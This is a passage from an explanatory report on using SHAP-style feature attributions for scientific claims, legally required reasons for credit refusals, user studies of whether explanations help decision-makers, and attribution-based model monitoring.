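In real measurements, batch effects are a likely source of suppressors. Laboratories process samples in batches, and the batch shifts the readings of many genes. If the batches contain the same mix of patients, batch is unrelated to the disease, but a model can still use it to correct the readings, and the attributions will then give it credit. If one batch happens to contain more of the sickest patients, batch becomes a shortcut, and the attributions can look similar to those for a suppressor.

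Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, recommend correcting for batch effects separately within each training fold, because a correction computed on all the data leaks information from the test set. They warn that careless correction can also remove real biological signals. Public cancer databases have other weaknesses, including incomplete treatment records, limited diversity and few events.

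In *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, Yang and Liu (2026) recommend that researchers using SHAP resample the data to put intervals around SHAP values, group correlated genes into biological pathways, and validate models at several hospitals.

Grouping works well in the suppressor example, where the attributions of x₁ and x₂ add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, exactly the signal. Intervals don't help there, because every resampled dataset gives the same weights of 1 and −1, and the interval around x₂'s attribution of −0.5 therefore has zero width. A narrow interval shows that an attribution is repeatable, but the feature may still not be a marker of disease.

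Yang and Liu also suggest telling clinicians how far the predicted risk would fall if a blood measurement, such as the ratio of two types of white cell, had been lower. This describes only how the model's prediction would change, and lowering the ratio with a drug might do nothing for the patient. A clinician could easily miss that distinction if the statement appears under the heading of "actionable" advice.

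### Uncertainty intervals for importance

An interval for feature importance has to cover the uncertainty relevant to the claim. When a feature is shuffled 50 times on one trained model, the spread in the results reflects only the randomness of the shuffling. If the claim is about the world, the interval should also reflect which records were sampled and the randomness in training. This requires refitting the model on resampled data and computing importance on records outside each training set. Ewald and colleagues cite a demonstration that noise features can look important when researchers compute importance on the training data.

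The refits share most of their training records, so their results are not independent, and the usual formula makes the interval too narrow. A common correction replaces the variance of the mean, s²/m, with

s² × (1/m + test records / training records)

where m is the number of refits and s is the standard deviation of their results. Suppose 15 refits, each trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, give a mean importance of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.020. The usual 95% interval is 0.009 to 0.031, which excludes zero. The corrected one is −0.004 to 0.044, which does not.

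Another approach is to repeatedly shuffle the outcomes, refit the model and recompute the importance. This shows how large importance can get when no feature is associated with the outcome. Both approaches need a correction for the number of features, since testing 1,000 irrelevant genes at the 5% level produces about 50 false discoveries. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, combines importance measures with statistical inference.

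A suppressor will pass all these tests if the measure captures the predictive information a feature adds to the others, because x₂ does add information to x₁. Only choosing a different measure can prevent this mistake.

### A procedure for scientific claims

1. Decide which claim the study will make: that the model uses a feature, that the feature is associated with the outcome, or that it causes the outcome. For a causal claim, draw the assumed causes before computing anything.
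2. Check predictive skill on held-out data, keeping all the records from one patient or laboratory on the same side of the split. Compare the model with a constant prediction and a simple regression. If it does no better than the constant, stop, because its attributions can't tell anyone about the outcome.
3. For a claim about association, choose an importance measure that matches the question. Also test each feature by itself. If a feature helps the model but shows no association alone, it may be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and subject knowledge has to decide which is more likely.
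4. Refit the model on resampled data at least 15 times, and compute corrected intervals. Keep only findings that also hold for other types of model with similar accuracy.
5. Run controls with known answers. Shuffle the outcomes to see what a useless model produces. Plant a suppressor by adding random noise to an informative feature and including that noise as a new column. After confirming that the model uses the column, check that the measure from step 3 treats it as expected: a measure of association by itself should give it nothing. Compare the final ranking with one that ignores the model, such as genes ordered by variance.
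6. Test the hypothesis on evidence that played no part in forming it. For an association, this can be a new dataset from another laboratory. For a cause, it should be an experiment where possible, or a study designed to estimate causal effects.

The last step should also test features that the attributions ranked low. A biologist could switch off the 20 top-ranked genes and 20 low-ranked genes with similar variance, without telling the person who measures the results which are which. If 12 of the first group and 4 of the second affect the disease process, the ranking is probably informative, because a gap at least that large in favour of the top-ranked genes would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If the biologist tests only the top 20, 12 successes could just mean that most genes have an effect.

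## Giving reasons for decisions about people

A scientist can drop a finding that fails these checks, but a US lender that refuses a loan has to give reasons. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. European and medical rules impose different duties, and an attribution satisfies only some of them.

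### US lending rules

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, even one whose relevance may be unclear to applicants, such as the age of a car. But the notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

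The CFPB also issued two circulars on complex models, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. The second circular (2023) addressed whether lenders using AI could pick reasons from a sample checklist when those reasons were inaccurate.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models, so lenders gained little freedom. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), expects state enforcement and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders have to do. A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but none of the three major changes described in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concerns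 these notices.

Colorado goes further from 1 January 2027, when banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

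### European rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy in an automated assessment. The firm gave her only a score that suggested very good credit and a statement that it had weighted certain data about her equally.

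The Court ruled that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining. The Court suggested telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which the firm would find by querying the model rather than by computing an attribution.

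A lender can't always avoid this duty by having an employee make the final decision. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers most systems in Annex III, a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a person decides with help from a model.

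Article 86's start date is unclear. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. So the right may already be in force for a category of systems that does not yet legally exist. The same regulation exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Many private lenders' current models may therefore stay outside Article 86 for years, and the GDPR duty matters more for now.

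The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an Article 86 explanation must let people recognise violations of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight. Article 86 does not say this explicitly, and BEUC wants official guidelines that do. A feature attribution cannot show whether anyone supervised the system.

### Medical guidance

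The high-risk rules apply later to AI in medical devices, from 2 August 2028, as the law firm COBALT explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 86 covers these devices only if their use is also listed in Annex III.

For clinical prediction models, researchers have written their own guidelines. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting such models, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging their risk of bias. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, propose three additional checks:

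- Clinicians review explanations of single predictions and of the whole model to see whether they make sense.
- Developers repeat the SHAP calculation, for example on 1,000 resampled datasets, and reject a model whose leading features keep changing.
- Developers compare the leading features with medical knowledge, and reject a model that depends mainly on features with no plausible mechanism.

The first and third checks can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, but they test whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it faithfully describes the model. The third could also lead people to reject a model for using a suppressor variable that improves its predictions.

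| Rule | Technical question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Which scored factors counted most against this applicant? | Attributions with a suitable comparison group |
| Colorado's law | Which data did the system use, and are they correct? | A full list of inputs and their values |
| GDPR | How did the system use the data, and what change would have altered the result? | A plain description of the procedure, plus queries |
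| AI Act, Article 86 | What did staff do with the output, and what mainly determined the decision? | A record of the process, plus attributions or queries |
| Clinical guidance | Do the same features lead after resampling, and do they make medical sense? | Repeated attributions and expert review |

### From attributions to reason codes

A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "missed payment", that a lender puts in a notice. The CFPB commentary describes two ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. They differ in whether the average covers all applicants or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

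If a scorecard simply adds up points, each shortfall is an interventional Shapley value with its sign reversed, and the chosen group is the background data. SHAP therefore extends an accepted method to more complex models, although the commentary doesn't settle whether the results count as substantially similar. Conditional Shapley values are a poor choice here because they can give credit to a feature the model ignores, and the reasons must relate only to factors the lender scored.

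The reasons given for a refusal can change with the comparison group. In the running example, the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk of 0.35 or more. Compared with all past applicants, the missed payment has an attribution of 0.21 and high debt has 0.16, so both would appear in the notice. But the applicants who only just pass have high debt, no missed payment and a risk of 0.30. Compared with them, the missed payment has an attribution of 0.50 and debt has 0.

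The group that barely passes is usually the better choice, because refused applicants want to know what separated them from approval. Here it also identifies the one problem whose removal would reverse the decision. However, the notice then omits any problem that the applicant shares with the whole group.

The other choices are easier to see with more features. Suppose another lender estimates an applicant's risk at 34%, compared with 12% for its comparison group, and SHAP divides the difference as follows:

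| Feature | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missed payment in the past year | +6.0 |
| Card balances as a share of limits | +5.0 |
| Number of cards near their limit | +4.0 |
| Recent credit applications | +3.0 |
| Length of credit history | +2.9 |
| Time in current job | +2.6 |
| Time at current address | +2.0 |
| Income | −3.5 |

The lender can turn these numbers into reasons in six steps.

1. Find the part of the process that refused the applicant. If an automatic rule did it, such as a ban on recent bankrupts, that rule is the reason and the attributions are irrelevant. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
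2. Group features that describe the same problem. The two card features become "use of available credit" with 9.0 points, which moves them ahead of the missed payment. Combining time in job with time at address would give 4.6 points and third place, so the lender should fix its groups in advance. It should also avoid mixing features with opposite effects. Combining income with time in job gives −0.9, and the short time in the job would disappear from the notice.
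3. Keep only what counted against the applicant. Ranking by absolute size would put income third, although it helped.
4. Choose a cut-off. With only the card features grouped, the top four are use of available credit, the missed payment, recent applications and length of credit history.
5. Look for ties at the cut-off. If repeated runs can't separate length of credit history from time in job, dropping one of them is arbitrary. The lender could list five reasons, or stop after the first two, where the points fall from 6.0 to 3.0. Whether the third reason is still a "principal" one is a legal judgement, so the lender should settle its rule with a lawyer before applying it.
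6. Test each reason by changing the feature to a typical value from the comparison group and running the model. If the risk rises, the feature probably interacts with others, and the lender should investigate before sending the notice.

The key factors that accompany a credit bureau's score explain that score. Under the commentary, a lender that copies them has not met its duty to explain its own decision.

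### Reasons that change on a rerun

The protocol described earlier recommends withholding a ranking that changes between runs. A lender can leave its reasons unranked, but it can't withhold the reasons themselves. If one run attributes the decision to the loan amount and the next attributes it to savings, as happened for one applicant in the rerun experiments, the lender has no good basis for calling either a principal reason.

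Fixing the random seed would only hide the variation between runs. With 30 days to respond, the lender has time to use a large background sample and several runs. It should then store the result with the model version and background data, so it can answer a later complaint from the same record. If too many features remain tied to write a useful notice, the lender could group them or switch to a model whose decisions are easier to explain.

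### Reasons the applicant cannot act on

US law does not require reasons that an applicant can act on, and attributions often fail to provide them, as the earlier study of home-equity applications showed. Such reasons can still be useful. An applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment can dispute it, and in the running example, correcting it would be enough for approval.

This works only if the notice is specific enough for the applicant to check, as with "missed payment in March" rather than "payment history." The full list of data that Colorado requires is even better for finding mistakes, because an incorrect entry may not be among the top four reasons.

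### Attributions read as advice

People can easily mistake a list of reasons for a list of things to fix. An applicant whose notice mentions high debt might pay it off, apply again and get another refusal, as would happen in the running example. The lender should list the reasons separately from any changes it has tested. For example, it could write, "Without the missed payment, and with everything else the same, we would have approved this loan."

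Even that sentence describes only a past decision. The lender may replace its model, and changing one thing in real life often changes others. Closing a credit card, for example, reduces the total credit available, which can raise the share of that credit in use.

In medicine, the same mistake could injure someone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts *E. coli* infections in intensive care. SHAP ranked sedative use among its top five features, but sedated patients may simply be sicker. A doctor who withdrew sedation to lower the predicted risk could harm the patient without preventing an infection. They warn that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects, and hospitals should put that warning on the screen where clinicians see the values.

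### Why auditors need access to the model

Explanations can be made to hide a model's reliance on a feature, so an auditor needs direct access to the model. The Austrian case shows how little the recipient of an explanation can verify. The information given to the customer suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual profiling had led to a refusal over a payment of €10 a month. Without the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt that information.

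An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving the customer the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Rather than adopt that list, the CJEU ruled that a firm that claims the disputed information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general rule excluding trade secrets from disclosure.

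An auditor cannot tell from documents alone whether the stated reasons are true. The auditor also needs to run the deployed version of the system on chosen inputs and check that it reproduces past decisions. Under the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems, but only those within its remit.

Access also matters because accurate reasons can hide indirect discrimination. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A lender could truthfully give "rental history" as the reason for a refusal even if using it puts one racial group at a disadvantage. Lenders are no longer liable under Regulation B for such effects alone, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB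 Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. An auditor who wants to find these effects still has to compare outcomes between groups.

### Simpler models and the case against them

A scorecard that adds up points avoids several of these problems. The lender finds the reasons by subtraction, gets the same answer every time, and can show an auditor the whole calculation. The lender still has to choose a comparison group and a cut-off, and the applicant may be unable to act on the reasons.

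The lender's best reply is that a more accurate model refuses fewer people who would have repaid, and that a clear explanation is little comfort to someone who should have got the loan. This argument is good if the lender has measured the difference. The earlier comparisons suggest that boosted trees are often only slightly more accurate, though the newest foundation models may offer a larger improvement.

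A hospital can similarly argue that missing an infection is worse than having an imperfect explanation. Zhang and colleagues accept explanations of black boxes if developers test their stability, report them openly and validate the model clinically, but they still want interpretable models as a benchmark. In their infection example, the best of eight models was a support vector machine, which needed SHAP to explain it and had a modest AUC of 0.745. If logistic regression, another of the eight, was within 0.01 of that, a hospital that chose the support vector machine would be giving up readable reasons for a very small gain in AUC.

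The case for simpler models is stronger in lending than in medicine. A clinician can examine the patient and disregard the prediction, but a refused applicant may have no information beyond the lender's notice. Lenders should therefore require a larger gain in accuracy than hospitals do before they accept a model when the reasons for its predictions are hard to establish.

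## Finding out whether explanations help in deployment

Loan officers, fraud analysts and doctors often see attributions next to a model's score when making decisions. The attributions are supposed to help them accept good predictions and reject bad ones. Tests of faithfulness and stability cannot show whether this happens, because they leave out the person using the explanation.

### Why it is hard to measure

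The correct attributions are usually unknown, so researchers have to judge an explanation by the decisions people make with it. It can take years to find out whether those decisions were right, and a lender does not find out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

An explanation is likely to have a small effect, because the score shown with it already gives the model's conclusion. Comparing people who see both with people who see neither cannot show how much of any improvement comes from the explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, find this flaw in a study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with the model's score and SHAP values than with neither, but the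 score alone might have helped just as much.

Some people ignore explanations. When a hospital used SHAP to explain its nurses' schedules, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the explanations, according to *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*. If half the users ignore an explanation, its average effect halves, so a study needs about four times as many decisions to detect it, and few organisations have enough experts to make that many.

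### Eight Shapley explanations compared with none

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran an unusually large comparison, with 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, German credit, home-equity credit, income and card fraud. Participants saw the model's score, a chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short written reasons. The attributions came from one of eight versions of Shapley values, and a control condition had no explanation. Participants then judged whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

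The table shows odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation. Odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation. Bold marks the significant effects that the study highlights.

| How the version fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | **0.57** |
| Means | 1.05 | **1.49** | 1.17 |
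| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | **0.79** |
| Background rows (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the background | 1.19 | 1.20 | **1.52** |
| Values likely given the known ones (conditional) | 0.99 | **1.58** | 1.23 |
| Altered inputs with a chosen output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | **1.55** | 1.25 |
| Background rows with a particular output | 0.79 | 1.30 | **0.68** |

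No version reliably improved accuracy, but three significantly raised confidence. If people felt strongly confident in 40% of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%.

The accuracy results don't rule out a real benefit. The 95% interval for the most promising version runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. For people who are right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range corresponds to accuracy of 77% to 87% with one.

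Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, or relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Higher confidence is a reason to worry about this, but the study's measures (accuracy, time, confidence and clarity) don't show whether explanations made participants follow more of the model's mistakes.

The two versions that raised confidence the most, conditional and counterfactual, were also the least accurate, so the extra confidence was not a response to better explanations. To produce attributions within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. These networks found the same top feature as a slower calculation only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six.

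Standard scores for explanations did not predict people's reactions either. The version that used zeros had the best deletion score, and the one that used background rows with a particular output had the best insertion score, but participants found both confusing. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated credit on fewer features, although designers often assume shorter explanations are easier to use.

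### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two earlier experiments at one online retailer show how much study design can matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked three professional analysts to accept or decline transactions for which the retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Both experiments tested SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees.

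| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Also SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Also LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Also random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
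| Also irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, analysts were less accurate when they saw the score, and explanations seemed to recover much of that loss, although the recovery was not statistically significant. But half the transactions in that sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% in real reviews. The 2022 experiment used the real rate, increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition, and let analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they normally could. Under these conditions, the score made analysts faster, and explanations slowed them down again without measurably improving their decisions.

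Amarasinghe and colleagues measured success by the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the transaction and the cost of a wrongly blocked sale at 0.8 times. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because approving every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

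The two placebo conditions showed analysts random or irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address, instead of real attributions. Analysts felt less confident with the placebos, so they could evidently tell that these explanations were poor, but they lost no more money than with real attributions.

With only three analysts, the experiment can't show how others would respond. It also tested the explanations in a fixed order, with SHAP first and the placebos last, so the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations by the time they saw the random ones.

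### What people do when the model is wrong

An explanation is most valuable when it exposes a mistake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Some then saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw image explanations. Half of the predictions came from a standard model and half from a deliberately biased one.

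| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have lowered accuracy further or restored more than half of what was lost, so the result is too uncertain for a hospital to rely on explanations as protection against a biased model.

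Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce accuracy even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *MDEF-AI* lists time pressure, high system accuracy and prominent displays as primary causes of automation bias, so a study without time pressure may underestimate that bias.

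Other trials also found that explanations added little benefit beyond the prediction itself. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the review that describes this study, found a low risk of bias in only eight of its 51 studies. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy improved when participants saw the AI's prediction but not when they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81.

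Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without explanations, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found no significant change in confidence or in how often users accepted advice, although users welcomed the explanations. Eye tracking showed that users looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were supposed to check.

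### Where explanations helped

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but acknowledges that participants saw only correct advice. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with an AI more often will look helpful.

An invented example shows the danger. Suppose a model is right about 85% of cases, and an explanation makes staff more willing to accept its advice:

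| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept correct advice | 90% | 95% |
| Staff accept wrong advice | 50% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 84.5% |

A study with only correct advice would report a gain of five points, while one with a realistic mix of correct and incorrect advice would report a gain of half a point. In both cases, staff would catch half as many of the model's mistakes as before.

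Better evidence comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which people answered questions with an AI's help. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. These explanations gave people something to check, though they were not feature attributions. Saliency maps may have helped the radiologists in the lung-lesion experiment for a similar reason, since they could look at the highlighted spot and judge whether it was a lesion. A bar showing that income contributed −3.5 points gives a loan officer much less to check.

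Explanations can also help when people have no other source of information. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. One peak or valley determined the class, but it was hidden among random ones. When the explanations highlighted exactly the right place, participants predicted 69.0% of the classifications correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

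### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Evidence from image tasks counts against simply choosing the explanation with the best faithfulness score, though doing so would save the expense of a user study. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied images with a classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for new images. The study measured an explanation's usefulness as their accuracy relative to that of people who had trained without explanations.

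*Trustworthy Machine Learning* recounts that none of the methods beat that baseline on ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness scores predicted usefulness poorly, and on the husky-versus-wolf and leaf datasets, the more faithful methods were less useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) similarly concludes that attribution maps do little to help real users understand models in complex cases but are enough to spot biases in simpler ones.

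Baer and colleagues point out a weakness in such comparisons. The methods also differ in appearance and complexity, and their faithfulness scores are often close together. Their own experiment therefore kept the style of the highlights constant and moved them partly off the correct region:

| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
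| 55% | 52.5% |

Large errors in an explanation clearly mattered. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference because people were already close to guessing. Even with perfect highlights, only 14 of 51 participants could describe the pattern that determined the class. Faithfulness tests are therefore worth running first to reject bad explanations, but a good score does not show that people will understand an explanation or benefit from it.

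Asking users what they think of explanations is also no substitute for measuring how well they perform with them. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* found that clinicians valued all three types of explanation it tested, but it measured their opinions rather than their decisions. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of the explanations tracked the participants' own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

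### Designing a study

Suppose a lender wants to know whether to show SHAP values to the loan officers who review borderline applications.

1. Make the officer's decision the main outcome, weighted by its cost. Approving a loan that defaults usually costs more than refusing one that the applicant would have repaid. Record time and workload as well.
2. Use past applications with known outcomes. The lender knows the outcomes only for loans it made, so the results may not hold for the kinds of applicants it refused.
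3. Compare three conditions: the score alone, the score with a random explanation, and the score with the real one. Keep the scores identical, as Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend.
4. Make the random explanation look real. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to do this, in which researchers shuffled the pairs of features and contributions, and experts removed any that happened to be plausible. Use random explanations only on past cases, never on live decisions.
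5. Give every officer all three conditions in a random order, so that practice and personal habits affect each condition equally.
6. Include enough cases where the model is wrong, and report reliance separately from accuracy. The two key figures are how often officers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the user's initial decision, the AI's result and the user's final decision. These records show how often users change a right answer to a wrong one. But committing to an answer first may make users rely less on the AI, so the study should collect initial decisions only if users will also make them in their normal work.

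If officers do better with the real explanation than with the score alone, but no better than with a random explanation, the real explanation's content probably didn't cause the improvement. Officers may have just slowed down and looked more carefully, and a short reminder to do so might work as well.

### How many decisions the study needs

To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs about

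n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in accuracy from 84% to 88% takes 1,178 reviews per condition. Detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 60% takes 385 reviews of cases where the model is wrong. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, getting those 385 takes 2,567 reviews per condition.

Selecting cases so that the model is wrong 30% of the time reduces the requirement to 1,284 reviews per condition. The three conditions then need 3,852 reviews, or about 160 for each of 24 officers. At a minute per case, each officer would spend less than three hours. The analysis should reweight the results to match the real error rate. But officers may notice the extra mistakes and trust the model less than usual, so a lender with enough staff time should keep that rate when selecting cases.

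These numbers apply if every officer works in all three conditions. If each officer worked in only one, and lasting differences between officers explained 5% of the variation in correct decisions, the accuracy comparison would need about nine times as many reviews. This is because 160 decisions from one person provide less information than one decision each from 160 people.

Before the study starts, the lender should also decide how much harm is acceptable. For example, it could require the 95% interval to rule out a rise of more than ten percentage points in the acceptance of wrong advice. A non-significant result is not enough to rule out harm, since a small study can easily miss a harmful effect.

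Language models can serve as cheap participants in a pilot. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges of an energy forecasting model, with and without written versions of its SHAP values. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the language models worse at flagging unreliable predictions for unusual inputs. A pilot like this can reveal a badly written explanation, but it can't establish how loan officers will behave.

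### A staged rollout

Success on past cases doesn't guarantee success in live use. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI system. The system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and the operators' biopsy recommendations were no better with it. The lender should therefore introduce explanations gradually:

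1. Compute explanations for live applications without showing them. Check their speed, completeness residuals and stability for a few weeks.
2. Show explanations to officers for a random 10% of applications, then for half, with a review before each increase.
3. If the results remain good, show them for all but a random 10%. This permanent holdout lets the lender keep measuring the effect as officers' habits change.

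With 2,000 reviews a month, a 10% holdout takes nearly four months to collect enough cases to detect a four-point difference in accuracy. Loan outcomes arrive much later. In the meantime, a second officer who sees neither the score nor the explanation can review a random sample. The lender can also add past applications with known outcomes to the queue, provided officers know it does this.

### Monitoring with attributions

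Attributions can also help monitor the model itself before outcomes are available. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares the attributions for new cases with those for the training data and calls a difference "explanation shift". In his experiments, monitoring this shift was more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour than monitoring the data alone.

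In the running loan example, suppose the share of applicants with both a missed payment and high debt rises from 40% to 50%, and the share with neither falls from 40% to 30%. The average predicted risk rises from 0.43 to 0.50. With the original background data, the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.04 for the missed payment and from 0 to 0.03 for debt. These changes show how much each feature contributed to the increase in predicted risk.

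Attributions can also reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. If missed payments become rarer and high debt becomes more common, the average score may stay the same while the average attributions for the two features move in opposite directions. Interventional attributions are unaffected by shifts in features the model doesn't use, which avoids false alarms about the model.

To compare whole distributions, the lender can train a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones and measure its AUC on held-out cases. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. Mougan Navarro uses a similar test to check whether attributions differ between social groups.

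This kind of monitoring can miss a loss of accuracy. If a recession makes people with high debt default more often but the applications look the same, the scores and attributions will not change. The lender needs new outcomes to find out that the model has become inaccurate. It can then look for the cause by comparing the leading features in correct and incorrect predictions, as *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests.

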